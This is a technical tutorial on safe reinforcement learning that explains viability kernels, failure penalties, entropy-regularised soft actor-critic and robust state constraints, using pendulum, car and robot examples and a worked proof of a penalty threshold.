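# Safe reinforcement learning under state constraints and unknown disturbances: failure penalties and entropy regularisation

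## Failure states, viable actions and entropy: the terms of the problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a further condition, commonly a state constraint, which means that the agent must never enter certain states, such as a robot lying on the floor or a car against a wall. Ideally the constraint also holds under unmodelled disturbances to the agent's actions or surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a motor that overshoots its command. Two simple and popular changes to the reward can affect whether the agent meets the constraint. Designers often subtract a penalty when the agent fails, and many standard algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the agent's choice of actions, mainly to help it explore.

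The pendulum task in *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example of the difficulty. The pendulum starts upright above its pivot, and a motor can twist it either way. The reward at each step is minus the squared difference between the pendulum's angle and a target 40 degrees from upright, so the agent gets more reward by leaning the pendulum towards the target. But the motor is too weak to hold it there. With the usual constants of this benchmark, full torque balances gravity only out to about 24 degrees, and a pendulum at rest beyond that point falls. Any angle of 90 degrees or more counts as failure. The safe behaviour with the highest reward is, roughly, to lean the pendulum as far as the motor can hold it, but a small push there can make it fall. Keeping the pendulum straighter gives less reward but leaves more room for error.

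### The decision process

The state of the pendulum is its angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque between −2 and 2. A transition rule gives the next state, and a reward function gives a number for each step. These four parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The state must therefore include the velocity, because where a pendulum at 20 degrees goes next depends on whether it is swinging up or down.

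In general the transition rule may involve chance, but the theory in *Viability of Future Actions* assumes a deterministic rule, $x' = f(x,a)$, where $x$ is the state, $a$ the action and $x'$ the next state. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, so strictly it covers a pendulum only once the angles, velocities and torques are discretised.

A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ to each action in each state. At 10 degrees of lean a policy might push outward with probability 0.6, push back with probability 0.3 and do nothing with probability 0.1. The return of a policy is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

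$$G(x,\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(X_t, A_t)$$

Here $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps at a reward of −1 each contribute −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The penalty for a fall 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value with $\gamma = 0.99$, and for about 0.6 per cent with $\gamma = 0.95$. A large enough failure penalty can offset this discounting, so the size it needs depends on $\gamma$.

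The action value $Q(x,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible ever after. For a pendulum already near the last angle the motor can hold, an outward push brings a better reward on the next step and, if a fall follows, a poor action value. Action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the first reward and everything that comes later:

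$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b)$$

An agent that knows $Q$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state, without planning ahead.

### States that have not failed but will

The failure set $\mathcal{X}_C$ contains the states the agent must never enter. For the pendulum, these are the states with an angle of 90 degrees or more. Forbidding only the actions whose next state lies in the failure set is not enough, because the constraint may become impossible to satisfy later, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions*. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 56 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a wall on a road too narrow to turn, it will hit the wall in a little under two seconds even under full braking. A check on the next state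 alone would still approve the car's actions until just before the crash, when every available action would lead to the failure set.

What the agent needs is a constraint that it can go on satisfying. The viability kernel $\mathcal{X}_V$ supplies it:

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{\, x : \text{some policy started in } x \text{ keeps } X_t \notin \mathcal{X}_C \text{ for all } t \,\}$$

The viability kernel is the largest safe set. It contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, and every policy fails within finite time from any other state. The car 40 metres from the wall is outside the kernel, and so is a pendulum at rest at 40 degrees. The kernel's boundary can be far from any state that looks like failure. For a simple model of a hopping robot at one fixed energy, *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) puts the boundary at a normalised hopping height of 0.675.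 A robot that starts below this height can only hop lower until it falls.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a spaceship hovers over ground where gravity gets stronger near the surface. The ship has five states, of which state 5 is the crash, and three actions: a weak thrust, a strong thrust and free fall. We can find the viability kernel by removing the crash state, then repeatedly removing any state in which every action leads to a removed state. We remove state 4 because even the strong thrust there ends in the crash. State 3 stays, though only one action there avoids the removed states, by holding the ship in place. No other state drops out, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3}. A ship in state 3 can never get back to states 1 and 2, but state 3 is still viable because the ship can stay there without crashing.

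For a state $x$ inside the kernel, an action $a$ is viable if $f(x,a)$ is also inside the kernel, and critical if $f(x,a)$ is outside it. By definition, every state in the kernel has at least one viable action, and taking it leads to another state in the kernel, so a viable action is always available. A policy is therefore safe exactly when it never takes a critical action. For the car 57 metres from the wall, full braking is viable and another second of coasting is critical. At 200 metres, both are viable. The spaceship in state 3 has one viable action and two critical ones.

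A critical action may not look like a mistake when the agent takes it. The failure it causes can come many steps later, after a run of good rewards, so an agent that learns from experience has to work out which earlier action was responsible.

The meaning of "critical set" has changed. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) introduced the term and defined it relative to a given controller to be made safe. The set contained only actions that leave the kernel and are at least as close to the controller's choice as the nearest viable action. A safety filter for that controller can ignore other actions that leave the kernel, since it would never select them. The 2025 paper drops the reference to a controller and includes every action that leaves the kernel, and this report uses that definition from here on. The two definitions agree when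 the controller picks its actions uniformly at random.

These ideas come from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and coworkers developed from 1976 on, at first mainly for economics and biology. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) describes the theory's aim as finding the "regulation map", which assigns to each state its set of viable controls. If that set is empty, the state lies outside the kernel. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) notes that a system is easier to regulate robustly when these sets are larger, and that a state is more robust the farther it is from the boundary. Heim and colleagues turned the first of these remarks into a safety measure, which is the number of viable actions in a state, or their volume when actions are continuous. In state 3 of the spaceship example, this measure is 1.

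Knowing the kernel would solve the safety problem, but it is seldom available. The general method computes it on a grid covering all states and actions, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) calls the general case intractable and reports that faster approximate methods can handle about six to ten dimensions for particular classes of system. Both methods also need a model of the dynamics. Much of the appeal of a failure penalty is that the designer only has to recognise a failure when it happens, and the learning algorithm has to discover the rest.

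### Entropy and the soft value

Shannon entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy in state $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \ln \pi(a \mid x)$$

Four equally likely actions have entropy ln 4 = 1.39, two have ln 2 = 0.69, and an action taken with certainty has 0. Uneven probabilities give values in between. For example, four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have entropy 0.94. With $n$ actions, the entropy is at most $\ln n$, which it reaches only when all of them are equally likely.

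Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning pays the agent for this randomness at every step. Write $S(x,\pi)$ for the discounted sum of the entropies along a trajectory, which has the same form as the return with $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid X_t))$ in place of the reward. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[G(x,\pi)] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}[S(x,\pi)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the policy's random choices. The temperature $\alpha$ is the exchange rate between the two currencies. At $\alpha = 2$, spreading the choice evenly over four actions is worth 2.77 units of reward per step. At $\alpha = 0$ the ordinary objective comes back.

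Because the entropy is a sum over future steps, the agent collects it in the same way as reward, and a state is worth more if it leads to places where the agent can afford to be random. That is the difference between an entropy bonus and simply shaking the agent's actions from outside. The best achievable sum of reward and weighted entropy is the soft value. For a state-action pair, the soft action value $q$ satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

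$$q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \alpha \ln \sum_b \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x',b)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The first action $a$ is fixed, so $q$ counts entropy only from the next step on. The maximum in the ordinary equation has given way to a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the policy that attains the optimum is the softmax policy:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(q(x,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(q(x,b)/\alpha)}$$

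It isn't obvious where these formulas come from, but a few lines of algebra suffice. Take one state, write $q(b)$ for the value of each action there, $V = \alpha \ln \sum_b \exp(q(b)/\alpha)$ for the logarithmic term, and $\sigma(b)$ for the softmax probability of action $b$. Then $q(b) = V + \alpha \ln \sigma(b)$. Substituting this into the quantity that the agent wants to maximise gives, for any policy $\pi$,

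$$\sum_b \pi(b)\, q(b) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi) = V - \alpha \sum_b \pi(b) \ln \frac{\pi(b)}{\sigma(b)}$$

The last sum is the relative entropy between $\pi$ and $\sigma$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So no policy can do better than $V$, and the softmax policy achieves $V$.

A state with two actions, of values 1 and 0, illustrates the effect of the temperature $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the softmax policy takes the better action with probability 0.73, and the soft value of the state is 1.31, of which 0.73 is expected reward and 0.58 is the entropy bonus. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of the better action exceeds 0.9999 and the soft value is almost equal to the ordinary maximum, 1. At $\alpha = 10$, the policy is close to uniform, with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, and the soft value is 7.44, nearly all of it from the entropy bonus. When $n$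 actions have the same value $v$, the soft value is $v + \alpha \ln n$, so additional equally good actions raise the soft value but leave the ordinary maximum unchanged.

### Soft actor-critic and the mode policy

On a small grid, a computer can solve the soft Bellman equation by starting from any values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) proves this convergence under mild conditions and identifies two obstacles in larger problems. With continuous or very many actions, an algorithm cannot compute the sum over $b$ exactly, and sampling an action from the softmax distribution is intractable in general.

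The usual way around both is soft actor-critic (SAC). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* as an algorithm that aims "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". It trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates the soft action values, and the actor outputs a probability distribution over actions that is easy to sample. The agent acts, stores each transition in a memory, and repeatedly draws old transitions from it. With each draw, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate closer to the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, then moves the actor closer to the softmax of the critic's estimates. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists the same ingredients: separate actor and critic, reuse of old data, and entropy maximisation for stability and exploration. SAC remains a standard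 tool, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it among the major families of deep reinforcement learning. SAC does not refer to a failure set or a viability kernel, so any safety it provides has to come through the reward.

A softmax policy over all actions is never strictly safe if critical actions exist, however low their values. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability in every state. For example, if an agent gives critical actions a total probability of 0.001 at each step, its chance of taking at least one over a 200-step pendulum episode is about 18 per cent.

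Practitioners commonly avoid this by training a random policy and deploying its mode policy, which takes the trained policy's most probable action in each state, breaking ties at random. In the example with values 1 and 0, the mode policy takes the first action every time at all three temperatures. For a softmax policy, the most probable action is also the one with the highest soft value. Soft values include the entropy of all later steps, so the entropy bonus still affects the mode policy after the randomness is removed, and its choices can differ from those of the ordinary optimal policy. It may, for example, keep the pendulum more upright than the reward alone would justify. Haarnoja and colleagues' case for entropy concerns training, while the 2025 paper by Massiani and colleagues is about this remaining effect on the finished policy.

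### Two questions

The first question is whether the failure penalty $p$, the amount subtracted from the reward when the agent fails, preserves safety and optimality. The designer wants the best policy among the safe ones, which is the zero-risk case of a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm instead maximises a single objective in which failure only lowers the return. The penalty preserves safety if the resulting policy never leaves the viability kernel, and it preserves optimality if that policy does the task as well as any safe policy can. If the penalty is too small, a policy that fails could still earn the highest return. A very large penalty might, as far as one can tell in advance, make the agent too cautious to do the task. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues observe that engineers had mostly set $p$ by rule of thumb, and they ask under what conditions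 on $p$ the two problems have the same solutions.

The second question is whether an entropy bonus improves robust safety, meaning that the agent continues to avoid the failure set under disturbances stronger than those it met in training. The disturbance tested is action noise, a random change to the action between the agent's choice and its execution, such as an extra twist on the pendulum. The bonus may help an agent that has already learned to avoid critical actions. Such an agent can gain entropy only in states where several viable actions remain, and Aubin remarked in 1982 that a system is easiest to keep alive from those states. Before the agent has learned this, the bonus could do harm, because it rewards trying every action, including critical ones.

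## Writing down the constraint and the disturbance

Before choosing an algorithm, the designer must state what counts as safe and what may go wrong. "The pendulum must not fall" can mean at least three constraints. A policy can satisfy one and violate another, so a guarantee proved for one may not hold for the others.

### Three forms of the constraint

Take the pendulum again, with episodes of 200 steps, and suppose that a fall ends the episode. The strictest constraint is never to fail:

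$$\mathbb{P}[X_t \notin \mathcal{X}_C \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

Here $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability over everything random, including the policy's choices. Massiani and colleagues (2025) define a safe policy this way. The constraint depends only on which trajectories can occur, so a policy that drops the pendulum once in a million episodes violates it.

A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, allows some failure. It adds a cost function $c$ to the decision process and keeps the expected discounted cost under a budget $d$:

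$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, c(X_t, A_t)\right] \le d$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this form among the most popular, because the cost has the same structure as the return and the same tools apply to both. For the pendulum, let $c$ be 1 in a fallen state and 0 elsewhere. A fall at step $t$ then adds $\gamma^t$ to the sum, which is called the discounted risk.

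A chance constraint limits the probability of failing at any time within a horizon of $N$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}[X_t \in \mathcal{X}_C \text{ for some } t \le N] \le \varepsilon$$

The table compares three invented policies, with $\gamma = 0.95$, a budget of $d = 0.01$ and a permitted failure probability of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ over 200 steps.

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Never fails | Within budget | Meets chance constraint |
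|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pendulum up in every episode | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls at step 10 in 1 episode out of 100 | 0.0060 | no | yes | yes |
| Falls at step 100 in every episode | 0.0059 | no | yes | no |

The last policy fails in every episode but still meets the budget, because discounting makes its expected cost slightly lower than that of a policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred. If an episode stopped with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the probability of falling before the stop would equal the expected discounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the stop comes after 20 steps on average, so a fall at step 100 adds very little to the cost.

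An agent will also use up a budget when failing earns more reward than staying safe. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues give an example in which one action is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 and leads to failure. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.01, their optimal policy takes the failing action with probability 0.1. Their formula counts only the first decision. If the agent faces the same choice at every step until it fails, it uses up the budget by taking the failing action with probability 1/11 each time. It then has about a 61 per cent chance of failing within ten decisions, and it eventually fails with probability 1.

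A budget $d$ can be converted into a chance constraint. A fall within $N$ steps adds at least $\gamma^N$ to the discounted cost, so the probability of a fall in that time is at most $d/\gamma^N$. To limit this probability to 1 per cent over 200 steps, the budget has to be about 0.0013 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.00000035 with $\gamma = 0.95$. It is simpler to leave the cost undiscounted. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of steps spent in failed states is never smaller than the probability of failing at least once. The two are equal if a fall ends the episode. If instead the pendulum stays down for the remaining 100 steps, each failure counts 100 times, and a budget of 0.01 permits only one failed episode in 10,000.

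The survey's formulas average over starting states, so a policy can meet a 2 per cent limit on failures while failing every time from the hardest 2 per cent of starts. The bounded-risk problem in *Safe Value Functions* avoids this by requiring the limit to hold separately from each state in the viability kernel.

These differences disappear when the budget is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1, whatever the discount factor. A problem with the never-fail constraint is therefore a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero. A failure penalty can replace the constraint exactly in this case, but generally not when the budget is positive.

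Softmax policies cannot meet the never-fail constraint when critical actions exist, so Massiani and colleagues use a weaker standard. They call a policy δ-safe if it gives each critical action a probability of at most δ. If every state has at most five critical actions, the chance of taking one in a 200-step episode is at most 1,000δ, so a δ of 0.00001 keeps that chance to at most 1 per cent.

Budgets suit harms that add up, such as wear or energy use. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) consider a constraint in expectation insufficient for collisions, where one violation can be catastrophic. However, Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually lower the reward.

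### Where the disturbance enters

A disturbance can change the executed action, the dynamics or the observation. In the pendulum task, the motor might deliver a torque of 1.5 when the agent commands 2. A gust might push the rod, or the rod might be heavier than the one used in training. The sensor might read 18 degrees when the true angle is 22.

Action noise is the mildest of these disturbances in one respect. If the executed action is always one the agent could have chosen, then in a single step noise can only have effects that the agent could have caused itself. A state without critical actions is then safe for the next step, however large the noise. A gust has no such limit, because it can push harder than the motor can.

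Observation errors do not change the physical state, but they make the agent act as if it were in a different one. The car in the earlier example travels at 30 metres per second and needs 56 metres to stop. If its rangefinder shows 90 metres to the wall, coasting for another second seems to leave 60 metres, which is enough. If the true distance is 80 metres, coasting leaves only 50 and the car will crash. To be safe, the agent needs an action that is viable in every state consistent with the reading.

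What the designer knows about the disturbance limits what anyone can prove:

- With a known bound, such as a gust torque of at most 0.5, a proof can cover every disturbance within the bound. The bound need not come from physics. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, compute a kernel for miniature race cars on a grid and treat the rounding to grid points as a bounded disturbance.
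- With a known distribution, a proof can give a probability of failure, even if no bound exists.
- With neither, the designer can measure how often the policy fails under chosen disturbances, or try to learn a model from data.

Learning a model also requires assumptions. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the unknown transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Their guarantee then has two probabilities, the chance of failure within the horizon and the confidence that the data did not produce a misleading estimate.

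### The viability kernel under a bounded disturbance

Write the dynamics as $x' = g(x,a,v)$, where $v$ is a disturbance from a known set $\mathcal{V}$. The robust counterpart of the viability kernel is the largest set $\mathcal{D}$ of non-failed states such that

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D} \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } g(x,a,v) \in \mathcal{D} \text{ for all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

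From any state in $\mathcal{D}$, the agent can avoid failure forever, however the disturbance varies within its bound. With finitely many states, we can find $\mathcal{D}$ by the same repeated removal as for the ordinary kernel, except that we now remove a state if, for every action, some disturbance leads to a failed or already removed state.

The pendulum shows how the set shrinks as the bound grows. With the usual constants, a motor of maximum torque 2 can hold the pendulum at rest against an outward gust of torque $w$ as long as

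$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2-w}{5}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. Without a gust the limit is about 24 degrees. A gust of 0.5 lowers it to 17 degrees and a gust of 1 to 12 degrees. A motor that may deliver 0.5 less than the commanded torque has the same effect on this limit as a gust of 0.5. If gusts can exceed 2 in either direction, a gust away from upright always beats the motor and the robust kernel is empty. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) likewise defines its kernel relative to a set of uncertainties and studies how the kernel varies with that set. It makes little sense to call a state robustly safe without naming the bound.

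The names for this set vary. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues call it the invariance kernel and give "discriminating kernel" as another name. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) reserves "invariance kernel" for systems with no agent, where the disturbance is the only input.

As Liniger and Lygeros point out, the agent in the discriminating kernel knows the current disturbance when it acts. In the definition above, the agent has to act first, and this order gives the "leadership kernel". Suppose a robot must stay at position 0, and its action and the disturbance each move it one step left or right. The robot can always cancel a disturbance it sees in advance, but if it has to move first, the disturbance can push it the same way and leave it two steps from 0. Action noise arises after the agent has chosen its action,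 so a discriminating kernel in the strict sense may include states that are not safe under action noise.

In simulations and experiments with the race cars, Liniger and Lygeros found that planning with the robust discriminating kernel led to safer driving but slightly longer lap times than planning with the ordinary viability kernel.

### When no state is safe for ever

If the gusts on the pendulum follow a normal distribution, their size has no bound, so every step carries a small probability of a push that no motor torque can counter. Let this probability be at least $q$ in every state. The chance of surviving $N$ steps is at most $(1-q)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. Even with $q$ at one in a million and 20 steps a second, the pendulum has at most a 37 per cent chance of staying up for 14 hours. The robust kernel is therefore empty, and every policy violates the never-fail constraint.

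Unbounded noise has this effect only when it can eventually cause failure from every state. A parked car, for example, stays safe under any amount of noise in its steering.

Asking for high probability instead of certainty does not help by itself. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) shows that any set in which a controller can keep the state for ever with at least some fixed positive probability contains a robust set, in which the controller can keep the state with certainty. So if no robust set exists, there is no probabilistic one over an infinite horizon either. With finitely many states, the proof is short. Let $m > 0$ be the highest probability, among states in the set, of staying in the set for ever, and take a state that attains it. Under the best action, $m$ is the average of this probability over the possible next states, counting any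 state outside the set as zero. No next state has a value above $m$, so all of them have exactly $m$. Under their best actions, the states with value $m$ therefore lead only to one another, whatever the noise does, so they form a robust set.

The remaining option is to shorten the horizon. Eisele and colleagues, who work at RWTH Aachen University like most of the group behind *Viability of Future Actions*, do this because they allow unbounded noise. Their finite-horizon viability kernel contains the states from which some policy avoids failure for $T$ steps with high probability:

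$$\mathcal{X}_V^{T,\varepsilon} = \{\, x : \text{some policy started in } x \text{ has } \mathbb{P}[X_t \notin \mathcal{X}_C \text{ for all } t \le T] \ge 1-\varepsilon \,\}$$

If the transition probabilities are known, a backward recursion gives the best achievable probability. Let $V_T(x)$ be 1 for states outside the failure set and 0 for failed states. Then, for each earlier step and each non-failed state,

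$$V_k(x) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]$$

and $V_k(x) = 0$ for failed states. A state belongs to the kernel if $V_0(x) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. For example, if the best policy still fails with probability 0.0001 at each step, it survives 200 steps with probability 0.98. The state is then viable for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but not for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The horizon has to be longer than the time it takes to fail. The car 40 metres from the wall will crash in a little under two seconds, but with a horizon of one second it is viable under this definition. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a stricter condition. From every state in their set, a controller must be able to keep the state inside *that same set* for $N$ steps with the required probability. A trajectory that stays in the set for $N$ steps therefore ends in a state with the same guarantee for the next $N$. The risk still accumulates.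 If the guarantee is 99 per cent for each $N$ steps, the guaranteed probability of surviving a hundred such periods is only 37 per cent.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove their results for deterministic dynamics and expect them to extend to disturbed systems with a non-empty robust kernel. If that kernel is empty, they advise using another definition of safety, such as a bounded-risk constraint.

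### Robust return and robust safety

"Robust" can mean that the return stays high when conditions change, or that the constraint still holds. Massiani and colleagues stress this difference in their 2025 paper because earlier robustness results for entropy-regularised policies, such as those of Eysenbach and Levine, concern the return.

Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 100 points per trip in calm weather. In strong wind, one policy crashes on 2 per cent of trips, earning nothing on those and 100 on the rest. Its return is robust because the wind lowers its average only to 98, but it is not robustly safe. Another policy is robustly safe because it stops whenever the wind rises and never crashes, but it averages only 10 points.

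In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the policy must keep its worst-case return above a limit when an adversary can shift each component of the agent's observation by at most a known amount at every step. The word "constraint" could mislead here, because this is a constraint on robustness and involves no failure set. A policy that occasionally crashes still satisfies it if its average return is high enough.

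A failure penalty connects the two meanings. Suppose a trip can earn at most 100 points before penalties, each crash subtracts 10,000 points, and a method guarantees an expected return of at least 90 under every allowed disturbance. Then the crash probability is at most $(100-90)/10{,}000$, or 0.1 per cent. The guarantee on expected return therefore implies a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure but does not rule it out.

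### What a specification must state

The table lists what a designer has to settle, with the corresponding choices in the 2025 paper by Massiani and colleagues.

| To be stated | *Viability of Future Actions* |
|---|---|
| Which states count as failure | A given failure set |
| Form of the constraint, with any budget, probability and horizon | Never fail, over an infinite horizon |
| Starting states from which it must hold | Every state in the viability kernel |
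| Whether it must hold during training or only afterwards | Afterwards |
| Where the disturbance enters | The executed action |
| What is known about the disturbance | No model in the theory; the tests use stronger noise than the training |
| What must survive the disturbance | The constraint, rather than the return |
| Kind of evidence | Proofs without the disturbance, experiments with it |

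## When a failure penalty replaces the constraint exactly

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that when the failure penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem is also safe and optimal for the constrained problem. The proof covers deterministic dynamics and the ordinary return. With an entropy bonus, the two problems are only approximately equivalent.

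### The constrained and the penalised problem

The constrained problem asks for the highest return that a safe policy can achieve:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi \text{ safe}} G(x,\pi), \qquad x \in \mathcal{X}_V$$

The penalised problem allows every policy and subtracts a multiple of the discounted risk $\rho$:

$$V_p(x) = \max_{\pi} \left[ G(x,\pi) - p\,\rho(x,\pi) \right]$$

Failure ends the episode here, so a policy that fails at step $t$ has a risk of $\gamma^t$.

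Massiani and colleagues call $V_p$ a safe value function if *every* policy that attains it is safe and is also optimal for the constrained problem. The definition covers every such policy because a learning algorithm may return any of the optimal policies, and the designer cannot choose which.

Safe policies incur no penalty, so their penalised objective equals their return. If a policy that maximises the penalised objective is safe, then no safe policy has a higher return. To prove the equivalence, it remains to show that the maximising policies are safe when $p$ is large enough.

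### The proof

The proof concerns a state in the viability kernel where the agent can choose either a viable action or a critical one. It bounds the critical action's value from above and the viable action's value from below.

For the critical action, Massiani and colleagues assume that failure follows within a bounded time. From any state outside the kernel, the agent fails within $T_f$ steps, whatever it does. Let $R_U$ be the highest reward available outside the kernel. The agent can collect at most $T_f + 1$ such rewards, counting one in the failed state itself, and discounting shrinks the penalty by at most a factor of $\gamma^{T_f}$. So for every state $x$ outside the kernel,

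$$V_p(x) \le R_U \, \frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

(If $R_U$ is negative, it should be replaced by zero here, because an agent that fails sooner collects fewer negative rewards.) The right-hand side falls without limit as $p$ grows.

Inside the kernel, values cannot fall in this way. The agent can always follow the best safe policy, which earns $V(x)$ and never incurs the penalty. Therefore $V_p(x) \ge V(x)$, and the lowest value of $V$ over the kernel is a lower bound on $V_p$ there that does not depend on $p$.

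Now let $R_{\text{crit}}$ be the highest immediate reward for a critical action and $R_{\text{via}}$ the lowest for a viable one. Every critical action is worse than every viable action if

$$R_{\text{crit}} + \gamma \max_{x \notin \mathcal{X}_V} V_p(x) \;<\; R_{\text{via}} + \gamma \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}_V} V(x)$$

Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition because it compares the values of states directly. The left side decreases without bound as $p$ grows and the right side is fixed, so a large enough penalty always satisfies the condition. An optimal policy then never takes a critical action, so it is safe and, by the earlier argument, also optimal for the constrained problem.

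In continuous time no single action takes the agent out of the kernel, so the paper compares whole policies. It takes any unsafe policy, finds the last moment at which its trajectory is still inside the kernel, and builds a second policy that follows the first until just before that moment and then switches to a safe backup. The two policies collect the same rewards up to the switch, so comparing them again reduces to comparing values inside and outside the kernel, and the second policy has the higher value.

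Once the condition holds, $V_p = V$ everywhere in the kernel, so values there no longer depend on $p$. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million lowers values only in states that an optimal agent starting in the kernel never visits. In the exact solution, a very large penalty therefore does not make the agent too cautious to do its task.

A sufficient penalty doesn't make the agent cautious. A state at the very edge of the kernel incurs no extra penalty as long as the agent can stay in the kernel from there. Without an entropy bonus, the optimal policy for the pendulum still leans it about as far as the motor can hold it. The theorem concerns safety under the model's dynamics, so robustness requires something besides the penalty.

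### The threshold

Solving the zeroth-order condition for $p$ gives a sufficient penalty. Any $p$ above

$$p^* = \left[ R_U \, \frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{crit}} - R_{\text{via}}}{\gamma} - \min_{\mathcal{X}_V} V \right] \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

induces a safe value function. (The paper's version of $R_{\text{crit}}$ also covers actions taken outside the kernel, which can only raise the threshold.)

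The first term in the brackets is the most reward the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. The second is the largest immediate gain from choosing a critical action over a viable one, divided by $\gamma$ because the agent receives this gain one step before leaving. The third is the lowest possible value of the return the agent gives up by leaving. The factor outside the brackets compensates for discounting, since the agent may incur the penalty as late as $T_f$ steps after leaving.

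Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that somewhere in the kernel the best safe return is 0. The threshold is then:

| Longest time to failure $T_f$ (steps) | $p^*$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ | $p^*$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,147 | 68 |
| 100 | about 418,000 | 177 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, discounting shrinks a penalty 100 steps away so much that it must be several hundred thousand to outweigh a few small rewards.

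The threshold depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, and the agent in some part of the kernel can do no better than −1 at every step, the threshold for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T_f = 10$ rises from 23 to 32. It rises because failure ends the episode, so the penalty must also outweigh what the agent gains by avoiding further negative rewards.

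The formula gives an upper bound on the penalty a task needs. Its terms are worst cases, which may come from different states. For example, the highest reward outside the kernel may occur in a state that an agent never visits after leaving the kernel. The designer can rarely evaluate the formula, because most of its terms depend on the kernel, which is rarely known. Massiani and colleagues offer it mainly as a guide to what makes the required penalty large.

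The assumption about $T_f$ always holds when there are finitely many states. An agent outside the kernel cannot visit the same state twice before failing, because it could then repeat the loop forever, which would make the state viable. So $T_f$ is at most the number of non-failed states outside the kernel. The theorem also holds if failure does not end the episode, but the threshold must be higher to offset the rewards the agent can collect afterwards.

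### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues fully work out one continuous-time example. A robot on a shelf that runs from position 0 to position $L$ can drive at speed $v$ in either direction or stand still. If it crosses the edge at 0, it falls for a time $T_f$ and breaks. The reward deliberately favours falling. The robot receives +1 per unit of time while falling and −1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at $L$, where it receives 0. A reward at time $t$ is discounted by a factor of $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant.

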